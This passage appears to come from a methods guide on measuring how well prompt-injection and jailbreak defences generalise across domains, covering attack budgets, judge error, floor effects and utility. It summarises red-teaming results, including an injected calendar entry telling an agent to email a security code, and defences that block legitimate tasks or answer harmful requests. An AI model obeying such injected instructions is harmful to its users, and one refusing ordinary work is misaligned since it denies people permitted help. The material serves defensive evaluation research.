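To check for shared templates, the team can write a second attack template and test both templates in each domain. If ASR stays low in travel with the old template but rises in both domains with the new one, the filter depends on the wording. The team can also search the training data for the opening words of each test attack, as Liu did. This search finds only exact copies, so finding none doesn't prove the attacks are new.

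Shared attacker goals are harder to spot because the wording may differ. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes an extreme case, a public set of jailbreaks whose prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. It introduces a replacement set with 850 different requests. For the travel filter, someone should describe each goal in a few plain words and put equivalent goals on the same side of the split. "Send money to this account" and "refund this booking to this account" probably belong together.

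This list may also show that some kinds of goal are missing. Every goal in AgentDojo requires the agent to take some action. BIPIA also includes injections with unrelated but harmless tasks, and PIGuard was the only detector in Liu's breakdown that caught more than 39% of those. Adding more AgentDojo suites wouldn't have exposed this weakness.

The format of tool outputs can matter as much as their content. AgentDojo presents them in YAML, a plain-text data format, while τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, uses JSON. A detector called Prismor caught 72.2% of injections in AgentDojo but 15.2% in τ-bench, while another, Sheltron, caught 20.1% in AgentDojo and 95.2% in τ-bench. The two benchmarks also differ in their attacks, so these gaps can't be attributed to format alone. Converting the same outputs to another format and rerunning the test is a cleaner check.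 When Liu removed the YAML labels from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the injections it caught.

Whether a shared format is a flaw in the test depends on which agents the claim covers. Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Liu's search found no attack text that it shared with either, but its developers had trained it on tool outputs with planted instructions. That is sensible preparation if the claim covers agents whose tools return data in that form, but a claim about agents that read web pages needs a test on web pages.

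Datasets with different names can still contain near-duplicates of each other's tasks. Fomin found that 10.5% of samples had an exact copy in another dataset, and that all of these were harmless prompts. Holding out a dataset doesn't remove its copies from the others, so the held-out scores were probably slightly too high. The usual check converts each task to a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds its closest match in the training data. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that the closest match between its training tasks and AgentDojo's had a similarity of 0.725, where 1 means identical. The cut-off for counting two tasks as duplicates is a matter of judgement, so someone should read the closest pairs.

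The usual version of one popular image test deliberately repeats data across domains. Each domain contains the same 1,000 handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as leaking test data, so they gave each domain its own digits.

### Choosing settings on the held-out domains

A team can keep every travel task out of training and still tune the filter to travel. Suppose the team tries ten versions of the filter on the 15 booking tasks and keeps the best. If each version lets through 10% of attacks on average, a single version has about a 21% chance of blocking all 15, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 90%. The team would then report 0% ASR for a filter no better than the other nine. The 90% figure assumes that the versions succeed and fail independently, and it would be lower if the versions were similar.

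Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that the method for choosing settings is part of the method under test, and that researchers should specify it. They compared three:

- Set aside some data from each training domain, and choose the settings that do best on it.
- Run leave-one-domain-out within the training domains, choose the settings with the best average, then retrain on all of them.
- Choose the settings that do best on data from the test domain, which they call the oracle method.

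"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" does not treat the oracle method, which selects models by their accuracy on the test domain, as a valid way to benchmark. It says researchers who use the method anyway should disclose it and limit their access to the test domain. Even with only 20 evaluations on the test domain per method and no choice of when to stop training, the oracle method raised average accuracy by about two points. In one case, it raised accuracy on a set of coloured digits from 51.8% to 70.2%.

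Fomin's comparison between models has this kind of leak. For models other than Llama, Fomin chose the layer to take activations from based on accuracy on the held-out datasets. This would tend to raise the held-out scores, so the true gaps may be slightly larger than reported.

The detection threshold should also be chosen without using the held-out data. In Fomin's study, the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and a customer with a new application wouldn't know which to use. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), an evaluation by the detector's own developers, applies one threshold to all 16 of its benchmarks. This prevents tuning to each benchmark, but the developers chose the threshold on the same held-out folds they report, subject to a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, so the reported rate meets that limit by construction. They also include a useful check for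 hidden leaks, which is to train the detector on random labels. If it then does better than guessing, the pipeline is leaking the answers.

The simplest protection is to freeze the threshold, prompt and checkpoint (the saved version of a model) before anyone runs the held-out tasks, and to log every run. A team that later revises the defence needs fresh data for the next test. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) splits its data into three parts, revises its rules using errors on the second part and scores them on the third. Accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.7%, so the revision did more than fix the errors it was based on. However, all three parts cover the same four agents, so this result is weak evidence that the rules would work on a fifth agent.

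Choosing settings properly can take many training runs. With five domains and 20 candidate settings, the first method on the list takes 100 runs, or 20 for each fold. The second takes 405, because each fold needs 80 runs to choose the settings and one more to retrain. The second method also did worse in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, mostly because of the coloured digits, so the first is a reasonable default.

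### More domains or more tasks

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between testing a few domains thoroughly and testing many lightly. Suppose setting up a domain, with its tools, data and checking programs, costs as much as writing 20 tasks, and the budget covers the equivalent of 300 tasks. Suppose also that the defence fails badly in one domain in five, and that the team picks its test domains at random.

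| Domains | Tasks in each | Upper end of a domain's 95% interval if every attack fails | Chance that no weak domain is in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 4.5% | 51% |
| 6 | 30 | 11.6% | 26% |
| 10 | 10 | 30.8% | 11% |

If the claim names its domains, the team should spend the money on tasks in those domains. Only the first row could meet the 5% margin in the filter's written claim, and weak domains outside those named don't affect whether that claim holds.

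For a claim about untested domains, the last row is better. Ten tasks are too few to show that ASR is low in any one domain, but they can expose a serious failure. If half of all attacks succeed in a weak domain, a ten-task test would miss the problem about one time in a thousand. If a fifth succeed, it would miss the problem about one time in nine, so a team worried about moderate failures needs more tasks per domain. The best balance between the number of domains and the number of tasks in each depends on how much ASR varies between domains compared with between tasks. Once the team has some results, it can put both amounts of variation into a variance formula.

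Reynolds's point about green emeralds also implies that extra domains are worth adding only if they differ in ways that could affect how well the defence works. Fomin recommends datasets that cover different attack routes and formats.

A team that expects to revise its defence should also leave at least one domain out of every round before the final evaluation. Once developers change the filter in response to a leave-one-domain-out result, every domain in the rotation has influenced it, so none of them can still serve as an out-of-domain test.

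## Keeping attacks and scoring comparable across domains

The team has to attack the filter in each held-out domain and compare the results. Suppose the attack success rate is 5% in banking and 40% in travel. The filter may be weaker in travel, but the team may also have allowed more attempts there, chosen easier goals or used a judge that wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out conditions under which two ASRs are comparable. They treat each ASR as an estimate of a probability, and they define that probability with a threat model, which has three parts:

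- Success criteria: exactly which behaviour counts as a success for the attacker.
- Goal distribution: which goals attackers have, and how common each goal is.
- Conditions: what the attacker knows, can change and can spend.

They then set two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two probabilities would make sense if we knew both exactly. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own probability. They compare a failure of coherence to a medical trial that reports three-year survival under the standard treatment and two-year survival under a new one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but wouldn't make the comparison meaningful.

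Comparing domains is especially difficult because the goals have to differ. An attacker can't make a travel assistant pay an electricity bill if it has no tool for paying bills. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a similar problem in studies that compare ASRs across types of harm, such as crime and adult content. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests, so those in one category may be much harder than those in another. The comparison makes sense if the requests in each category match what real users send. Most teams won't have a record of real attacks on a travel assistant, but they can write goals for every domain from the same brief. For example, each domain could have one goal that leaks data and one that spends money, with a similar number of steps.

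Some goals may not be harmful, and a high ASR on those goals is weak evidence about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, for which the reported ASR without any attack was 80% to 94% in some categories. One request is for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline.

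The success criteria need to match across domains, but the procedure for checking them can differ. For example, a program can look for a payment in banking and a booking in travel. However, if it counts attempted payments but only confirmed bookings, the attack success rate will be lower in travel even if attackers hijack both assistants equally often.

### How the number of attempts changes the ASR

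Suppose each attempt on a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt succeeds on 40% of tasks within ten attempts. If the team allows different numbers of attempts in different domains, it can create a false gap between domains or hide a real one.

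| Case | Domain | Success per attempt | Attempts per task | Tasks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | Banking | 5% | 1 | 5.0% |
| False gap | Travel | 5% | 10 | 40.1% |
| Hidden gap | Banking | 1% | 50 | 39.5% |
| Hidden gap | Travel | 5% | 10 | 40.1% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a well-known jailbreak paper, which reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The paper's attack generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the rival generated only one answer. If each answer to a request had only a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success 98% of the time.

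To test how much the counting rule mattered, they used the same 100 harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct. They sampled 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings for how the model chooses words, and later added two higher temperatures. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the attack success rate (ASR) for a single answer stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, but they also raised others from almost no chance of success per answer to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 answers more likely.

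The formula applies to one task at a time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that applying it to an average over tasks generally gives the wrong answer. In the earlier booking example, attacks get past the filter half the time on a fifth of tasks and never on the rest, so the ASR is 10% with one attempt. With ten attempts it is 20%, and further attempts don't raise it. Putting the 10% average into the formula would give 65%. An evaluator therefore can't convert a published single-attempt ASR for one domain into a ten-attempt ASR to compare with another domain's.

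Keeping the result of every attempt solves this problem. If two of ten independent runs on a task succeed, a random five of them would include at least one success 78% of the time. Averaging this figure over all tasks estimates the five-attempt ASR. If an attack learns from its earlier failures, the team should instead count the tasks on which it succeeds within its first five attempts.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, recommend reporting the attack success rate (ASR) at every budget up to a shared limit. They measured the budgets of 11 jailbreak attacks in calls to the target model, because every such attack has to make these calls and an evaluator can count them. On Llama-3.1-8B, one attack had a higher ASR than another at 5 calls (60.5% against 43.5%) but a lower one at 100 calls (91.5% against 96.0%). The ranking of two domains could reverse in the same way, so a claim that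 a filter works as well in travel as in banking should state the number of calls allowed.

The same problem arises when evaluators try several attack templates. Suppose three templates each work on a different tenth of the tasks. The ASR is 30% if an attack on a task counts as successful when any template works, but 10% if only the best single template is scored. Evaluators should use the same scoring rule and number of templates in every domain.

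### Matching the effort behind the attacks

Even when each domain gets the same number of attempts, the attacks may be stronger in one domain. A team that built its filter for banking has probably spent weeks attacking banking assistants, and it may reuse those attacks in travel with a few words changed. The travel ASR will then probably be lower than it would be with attacks developed for travel, and the filter will seem to transfer better than it does.

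A fixed list of attacks also limits what the team can conclude. If every attack on the list fails in travel, the 0% ASR and any interval around it apply only to those attacks. A determined attacker can use the list and also try something new, so the ASR for the list is a minimum for what that attacker could achieve. Ma and colleagues found with PIGuard that the real figure can be far above that minimum.

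The team should therefore give the attacker the same resources in every domain. Besides attempts, these include the hours people spend writing attacks, knowledge of the filter, and use of other models to refine attacks. He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's own model separately from calls to the target. Among the attacks that sample repeatedly or use a model, the one that needed the fewest target calls (3.9 on average) made many calls to its own model.

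How attacks compare also depends on how many attempts each one gets. In Nguyen and colleagues' test on the model Vicuna-7B, one attack scored 64% and another 32% when the first could run five separate searches and the second got one answer. When they limited the first to one search and allowed the second five answers, the first scored 16% and the second 66%.

Repeating an unmodified request is a useful baseline for any elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported an ASR of 88% for its best specialised attack, although it used a different judge. If an elaborate attack beats repetition in banking but not in travel, the team probably hasn't adapted it well to travel.

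If the team can't match effort across domains, it should put more effort into attacking the held-out domains, so that any mismatch counts against its claim that the defence generalises. Equal effort doesn't guarantee equally strong attacks, because some applications give attackers more opportunities. The team therefore also needs the undefended baseline to check attack strength.

### How judge errors create a gap

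Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models and scored the answers in three ways. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers using detailed instructions. They reviewed 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only restated the request in English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker.

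Much smaller errors matter when few attacks succeed. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, and its specificity is the share of failures that it labels as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the ASR that such a judge will report on average:

observed ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose 2% of attacks really succeed in both banking and travel, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% in both. If its specificity is 99% in banking, the observed ASR there is 0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.8%. If its specificity is 95% in travel, perhaps because booking records are harder to read, the observed ASR there is 6.7%, and about three quarters of the reported successes are false. The filter looks more than twice as bad in travel only because the judge has a higher false positive rate there.

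Specificity matters more than sensitivity at these rates. Cutting the judge's sensitivity in banking from 90% to 50% would lower the observed ASR only from 2.8% to 2.0%. When most attacks succeed, specificity has little effect. If the true ASR is 60% and sensitivity is 90%, lowering specificity from 99% to 95% raises the observed ASR only from 54% to 56%. A team that checks its judge only on an undefended system could therefore easily miss errors caused by low specificity.

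Equal overall judge accuracy doesn't prevent a false gap in ASR either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true ASR of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The observed ASR is 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because the judge tends to miss successes on the first and to count failures as successes on the second.

Repeated attempts increase false successes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with 99% specificity would report a success on 39.5% of tasks after 50 attempts each, even if every attack failed and the errors were independent. The filter's written claim allows ten attempts per request and a margin of 5%. With the same judge, 9.6% of requests would count as successes even if every attack failed, so the filter would probably fail the test. Keeping false successes to 1% of requests would require a specificity of 99.9% per attempt.

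If an attack stops once the judge marks an attempt as successful, and a person later finds that it wasn't, nobody knows whether the remaining attempts would have worked. The team can avoid this by always running the full number of attempts.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

People can label a random sample of trials, and the team can use their labels to correct the judge's ASR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives:

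true ASR = (observed ASR + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For travel, this is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 2%. The result is very sensitive to errors in the estimated specificity. An estimate of 96% instead of 95% would give 3.1%, and 94% would give 0.8%.

The labels also need to come from the domain whose result they correct. Correcting the travel result with the judge's 99% specificity in banking would give 6.4%, leaving almost all of the false gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences in judge quality between subjects when language models graded answers to exam questions. It measured quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When Mistral Large graded another model's answers, its quality was 0.40 in mathematics but 0.09 in biology.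 Judge quality also varied with the model being graded, and in one case using the same correction for two models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. A filter may change how an agent responds, so the team should also label trials with the filter on and off separately.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures how much the judge overcounts on the labelled trials and subtracts that amount from the judge's ASR on the rest:

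corrected ASR = judge's ASR on unlabelled trials − (judge's ASR − human ASR, both on labelled trials)

Suppose the judge reports a 6.7% ASR on 1,000 travel trials. On another 100 trials, chosen at random, it reports seven successes and people find two. Subtracting this 5-point overcount gives a corrected ASR of 1.7%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this method is right on average and gives a formula for its variance, which includes the uncertainty from having only 100 labels. The standard error here is 2.3 points. Using the 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.4 points, so adding the judge's verdicts has made the estimate less precise. A refinement called PPI++ avoids much of this loss by giving less weight to the judge when its verdicts are uninformative.

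*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that applies PPI++ and chooses interval methods for small samples. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on a model judge's raw scores, even if the judge agrees well with people. In his simulations with scores from 1 to 5, tests were most likely to find differences that didn't exist when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one case with agreement of 0.81 the tests still found a false difference 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This can happen because agreement measures how well the judge matches people overall, so it can miss errors that are biased in one direction in one group but not in another.

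In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, six language models scored 860 real student essays on four topics, and their average scores showed "substantial" agreement with human raters. A test on the models' raw scores found a difference between topics so large that chance alone would produce it about twice in 10,000 studies. Trained raters had also scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics. The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. Correcting the models' scores with 30 human labels per topic removed the apparent difference. A judge that slightly overscores attacks in one domain could similarly lead a team to find a difference between domains that doesn't exist.

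The evalstats package reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each condition. If the team counts each domain as two conditions, one with the filter on and one with it off, five domains would need at least 300 labels. He also recommends randomly choosing which trials to label and never using them to tune the judge.

These minimums are low for tests in which few attacks succeed. With the travel judge described above, people and the judge have a 46% chance of agreeing on all of 15 random trials, and a 21% chance of agreeing on all of 30. PPI would then estimate the judge's error as zero and leave its 6.7% unchanged. In such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two invented trials to the labelled set, one with a false success and one with a missed success. This doesn't correct the bias, but it makes the interval account for possible errors.

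Arawjo also suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its verdicts and human labels is at least 0.2, and preferably at least 0.4. At a true ASR of 2%, the judge with 95% specificity has a squared correlation of 0.23, and the one with 99% specificity has 0.57. By his formula, if humans labelled 100 of 1,000 judged trials, those labels would be equivalent to about 126 labels with the weaker judge and 207 with the better one.

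With 15 booking tasks and ten attempts on each, people can read all 150 trials. In a larger test with a low ASR, they can read every trial the judge marks as a success, to remove false positives, and a random sample of those it marks as failures, to estimate how many successes it missed. The standard PPI formula doesn't suit these labels, because it assumes that people labelled a random sample of all trials.

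## Reading in-domain and out-of-domain attack success rates together

With comparable attacks and a checked judge, the team has four ASRs to compare: one with the filter off and one with it on, in each of banking and travel. Suppose they are these:

| Domain | ASR, filter off | ASR, filter on | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (in-domain) | 60% | 6% | 54 points | 90% |
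| Travel (out-of-domain) | 10% | 4% | 6 points | 60% |

Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the filter stopped 90% in banking and 60% in travel. If the team reported only the ASRs with the filter on, the filter would seem to work better in travel, because nine out of ten attacks on the travel assistant failed even without the filter.

### Which measure answers which question

The absolute reduction is the undefended baseline minus the defended ASR. The relative reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the baseline. The generalisation gap is the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain performance on any of these measures. Here, a positive gap means the defence does worse out-of-domain.

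| Question | Measure | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How often will attacks succeed in travel with the filter on? | Defended ASR | 4% |
| How many successful attacks will the filter prevent in travel per 100 attempts? | Absolute reduction | 6 |
| What share of otherwise successful attacks does it stop in travel? | Relative reduction | 60% |
| Do more attacks get through in travel than in banking? | Gap in defended ASR | −2 points |
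| How many fewer does it prevent in travel per 100 attempts? | Gap in absolute reduction | 48 points |
| How much smaller is the share it stops in travel? | Gap in relative reduction | 30 points |

The gap in absolute reduction is also called the difference of differences because it subtracts one before-and-after difference from another. Here it mostly reflects travel's lower baseline. Without the filter, only 10 attacks in 100 succeed in travel, so the gap would be 44 points even if the filter stopped all of them. If it stopped 90% of them, as it does in banking, the gap would be 45 points. The lower baseline therefore accounts for 45 of the 48 points, and the filter's weaker performance in travel accounts for the other 3.

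The relative reduction is usually the best measure for a claim that the defence works as well in a new domain, but it has weaknesses. It is unstable when the baseline is low, and tests for these measures have to allow for this. With 20 travel tasks, a 10% baseline means two successful attacks, so one success with the filter on gives a relative reduction of 50% and none gives 100%. The relative reduction also equals the share of attacks stopped only if the filter never helps an attack to succeed.

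The third weakness is that the attacks that succeed without the filter may differ between domains. If the travel assistant resists all but the cleverest attacks, those left for the filter to stop are harder in travel than in banking. The filter could then stop a smaller share of them in travel even if it handled any given attack equally well in both domains.

A customer deciding whether to install the filter instead needs the defended ASR, which measures the remaining risk, and the absolute reduction, which measures how much the filter would help. A travel company might reasonably decide that preventing 6 successful attacks per 100 attempts isn't worth the cost, even if the filter transfers perfectly.

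A similar pattern appears in published results. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, tested eight defences on 13 sets of tasks. One defence was PromptGuard, a detector from Meta that blocks text it classifies as an attack. These are its results against a plainly worded injection:

| Task set | ASR, no defence | ASR, PromptGuard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about short passages) | 86% | 24% | 72% |
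| Qasper (questions about long documents) | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| GovReport (summaries of long reports) | 85% | 85% | 0% |

PromptGuard's defended ASR is lower on Qasper than on SQuAD v2, although it stopped no attacks on Qasper. ASR on Qasper was already low without the defence, which leaves some doubt about how weak the detector is on long documents. The GovReport result removes most of that doubt, because ASR there could have fallen a long way and didn't. Injected text is a small part of the input in long documents, which may make it harder to detect. Geng and colleagues don't separate the task sets by whether they resemble PromptGuard's training data, so these results compare kinds of task and don't measure a generalisation gap.

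### When attacks fail without the defence

If attacks almost never succeed in a domain even without the defence, a useless defence will look as good as an excellent one. Because of this floor effect, the domain can't be used to test whether the defence works.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they tested Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. In Progent, a language model writes rules about which tools the agent may use, and a program outside the agent enforces them, which is why security researchers call this kind of defence "out-of-band". With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent, they used the first 8 user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired each task with every attacker goal in its suite, and ran everything three times. They left out the travel suite because the agent kept getting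 stuck in long loops.

| Suite | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent | Relative reduction | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 90% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 81% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | Undefined | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 84% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

No attack in workspace succeeded with or without Progent, so the defended ASR there, the lowest of any domain, doesn't show that Progent helped. Including workspace also makes the average defended ASR look better. Progent reduced the mean ASR from 25.8% to 4.2% with workspace included, and from about 39% to 6% with it excluded.

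Narisetty and colleagues checked whether the zero came from a fault in the test. In one workspace task, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to email a security code to the attacker. The agent read the entry, ignored the instruction and summarised the appointments. When asked directly, the agent could achieve three of the attacker's six workspace goals, so some attacks could have worked. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that this weak agent tends to ignore injections when its task is only to read and summarise. They base their conclusions about security on banking and Slack.

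Whether Progent worked better in the Slack or the banking suite also depends on the measure. It prevented more successes per 100 attempts in Slack (47.5, compared with 17.1 in banking), but in banking it stopped a larger share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In Slack it also cut utility by more than half, so it may have stopped some attacks by preventing the agent from doing much. This preliminary test comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and has only eight user tasks per suite. Its three runs varied little, but that doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how Progent would perform on other tasks.

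Stronger models make floor effects more common. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that runs on a separate machine and checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy. For AgentDojo's banking suite, the main rule let the agent send money only to known payees. The test used 20 pairs of user task and attacker goal for each condition, with two current models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without a defence, no attack succeeded against either model, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent.

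The gateway still reduced utility with no attack present, from 100% to 80% on both models, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Kodathala acknowledges that this makes the gateway "a net utility cost on this suite". The attack also did harm despite an undefended ASR of 0%. Fable 5 completed every user task without the attack and none with it, whether or not the gateway was in place.

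A defence can also raise the attack success rate where the baseline is zero. Kodathala tested spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. No attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at baseline, but 2 of 20 succeeded with spotlighting on. The increase could be chance, but it is a reason to keep checking whether defences cause harm in domains with a zero baseline.

Teams can raise a low baseline by using attacks adapted to the system, as Ma and colleagues did, or by allowing more attempts. They can use a more vulnerable model, although the result may not apply to the stronger model they plan to deploy. They can also measure an earlier step in the attack. The two models in Kodathala's study made seven tool calls that served the attacker, including two attempts to change a password, and the gateway blocked all seven. This is direct evidence that the policy blocks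 such calls, but not that it lowers the ASR, because no attack had succeeded without it.

Keeping only the tasks on which an undefended attack succeeded can make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose every attack has a 10% chance of success on each run. The team runs each attack once with no defence, keeps the 10% or so of tasks on which it worked, and reruns those with a filter that does nothing. About 10% of the attacks succeed this time, so the filter seems to have stopped 90% of them. To avoid this, the team should choose the tasks using one set of undefended runs and measure the baseline on those tasks with a fresh set.

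If the baseline stays near zero, the team should report the domain as untested. The filter's written claim sets a minimum baseline of 30%, so even the fall from 10% to 4% in travel would be inconclusive.

### A small gap can hide a weak defence

A defence that works badly everywhere has a small generalisation gap, because it has little performance to lose. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which classify requests to a chatbot as safe or harmful. The test compared their accuracy on prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 new prompts, many of which disguise a harmful request as business or research. These are the results for four of the models:

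| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Young concludes that generalisation should be the primary measure for guardrails. The results give good reason to distrust accuracy on public prompts, but choosing the model with the smallest gap in accuracy between public and new prompts would be a mistake, because ShieldGemma-9B has a much smaller gap than WildGuard-7B and is also less accurate on the new prompts.

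Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap and the second-highest accuracy on the new prompts, but it was wrong on half of them. Random guessing would be about as accurate and have no gap. Granite also classified only 65.7% of harmless prompts correctly across the whole test. In 11.1% of cases it answered the request instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the harmful content it was supposed to block.

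The prompt counts also affect how to read the gaps. Young reports 1,445 prompts, but the listed sources add up to 1,545, with the extra 100 among the harmless prompts. The reported accuracies fit the smaller total. The gap results cover only nine of the ten models.

A bigger problem is that the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through does well on harmless prompts, so its overall accuracy will be lower on the new set even if its accuracy on each type of prompt is the same.

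LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, was right on 97.3% of harmless prompts and 21.8% of harmful ones overall. Applying those rates to both sets would give an accuracy of 50.8% on the public prompts and 27.0% on the new ones, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains about 24 points of its 26-point gap. For Qwen3Guard, the mix explains only about 3 points of a 57.2-point gap, so that model did do much worse on the new prompts. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately.

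Even the Qwen3Guard result doesn't show why the model did worse. Young considers whether the model saw the public prompts in training (contamination), but notes that the data can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to get past guardrails. The study measures how well guardrails classify prompts, so it has no undefended baseline to show how often a chatbot would have given a harmful answer.

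### Measuring utility in the new domain

A defence that refuses every request transfers perfectly when transfer is measured by defended attack success rate (ASR), because refusing everything guarantees 0% attack success in every domain. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) makes the same point about detectors that block everything.

AttentionTracker, one of the detectors Geng and colleagues tested, comes close to this. Almost no attacks got past it on any of the 13 task sets, but with no attack present, it cut utility from 100% to 61% on SQuAD v2 and from 91% to 0% on a set of questions that the model answers using retrieved documents.

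The team should therefore measure utility with the filter on and off in each domain, just as it measures ASR. Geng and colleagues' results for DataFilter, which cleans untrusted text before the agent reads it, show how much this can change the conclusion:

| Benchmark | ASR, no defence | ASR, DataFilter | Utility, no defence | Utility, DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 42% | 8% | 52% | 68% |
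| AgentDyn | 40% | 3% | 56% | 25% |

DataFilter's reduction in ASR appears to transfer very well, but its effect on utility does not. The baseline ASRs are almost the same on the two benchmarks, and DataFilter cut ASR by 81% on AgentDojo and 93% on AgentDyn relative to the baselines. However, it raised utility by 16 points on AgentDojo and lowered it by 31 on AgentDyn, a gap of 47 points.

The design of the second benchmark probably explains much of this. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 user tasks about shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life. Each requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from outside text, such as a checkout page that says to log in first. The agent also has to change its plan as it learns more. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. A defence that ignores every outside instruction can therefore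 do well on AgentDojo but will fail at legitimate work on AgentDyn. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, had almost no utility on the new tasks.

CaMeL is a more extreme case. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without it. On AgentDyn, its ASR and utility were both zero with every model tested. Li and colleagues attribute such losses to defences relying on an initial plan. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies written for each suite, which also makes it harder to use in new domains.

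Defences that retrain the model can also affect how it handles tasks unrelated to attacks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to resist injected instructions. They tested the defended models on harmless questions from three exams covering science, general academic knowledge and competition mathematics. The defences' training data covers few such topics.

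| Model | Average accuracy, no defence | With StruQ | With SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 31.6% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| Mistral | 23.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |

These losses probably overstate the effect of unfamiliar topics. The paper describes a test with one question per prompt, but five of the six averages match its results from another experiment, in which the defended models answered two questions per prompt and often refused the second because of its position. According to the appendix, the undefended models answered one question at a time. Counting only the first question in each prompt reduces the average losses to between 3 and 7 points.

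Both models scored 0% on the mathematics exam without a defence, so this floor effect kept the exam from showing any loss of utility. Leaving it out raises the first-question losses to between 5 and 11 points. The experiment also has no comparison with harmless tasks on familiar topics, so it provides evidence of a utility loss in new domains but not of a difference between new and familiar ones.

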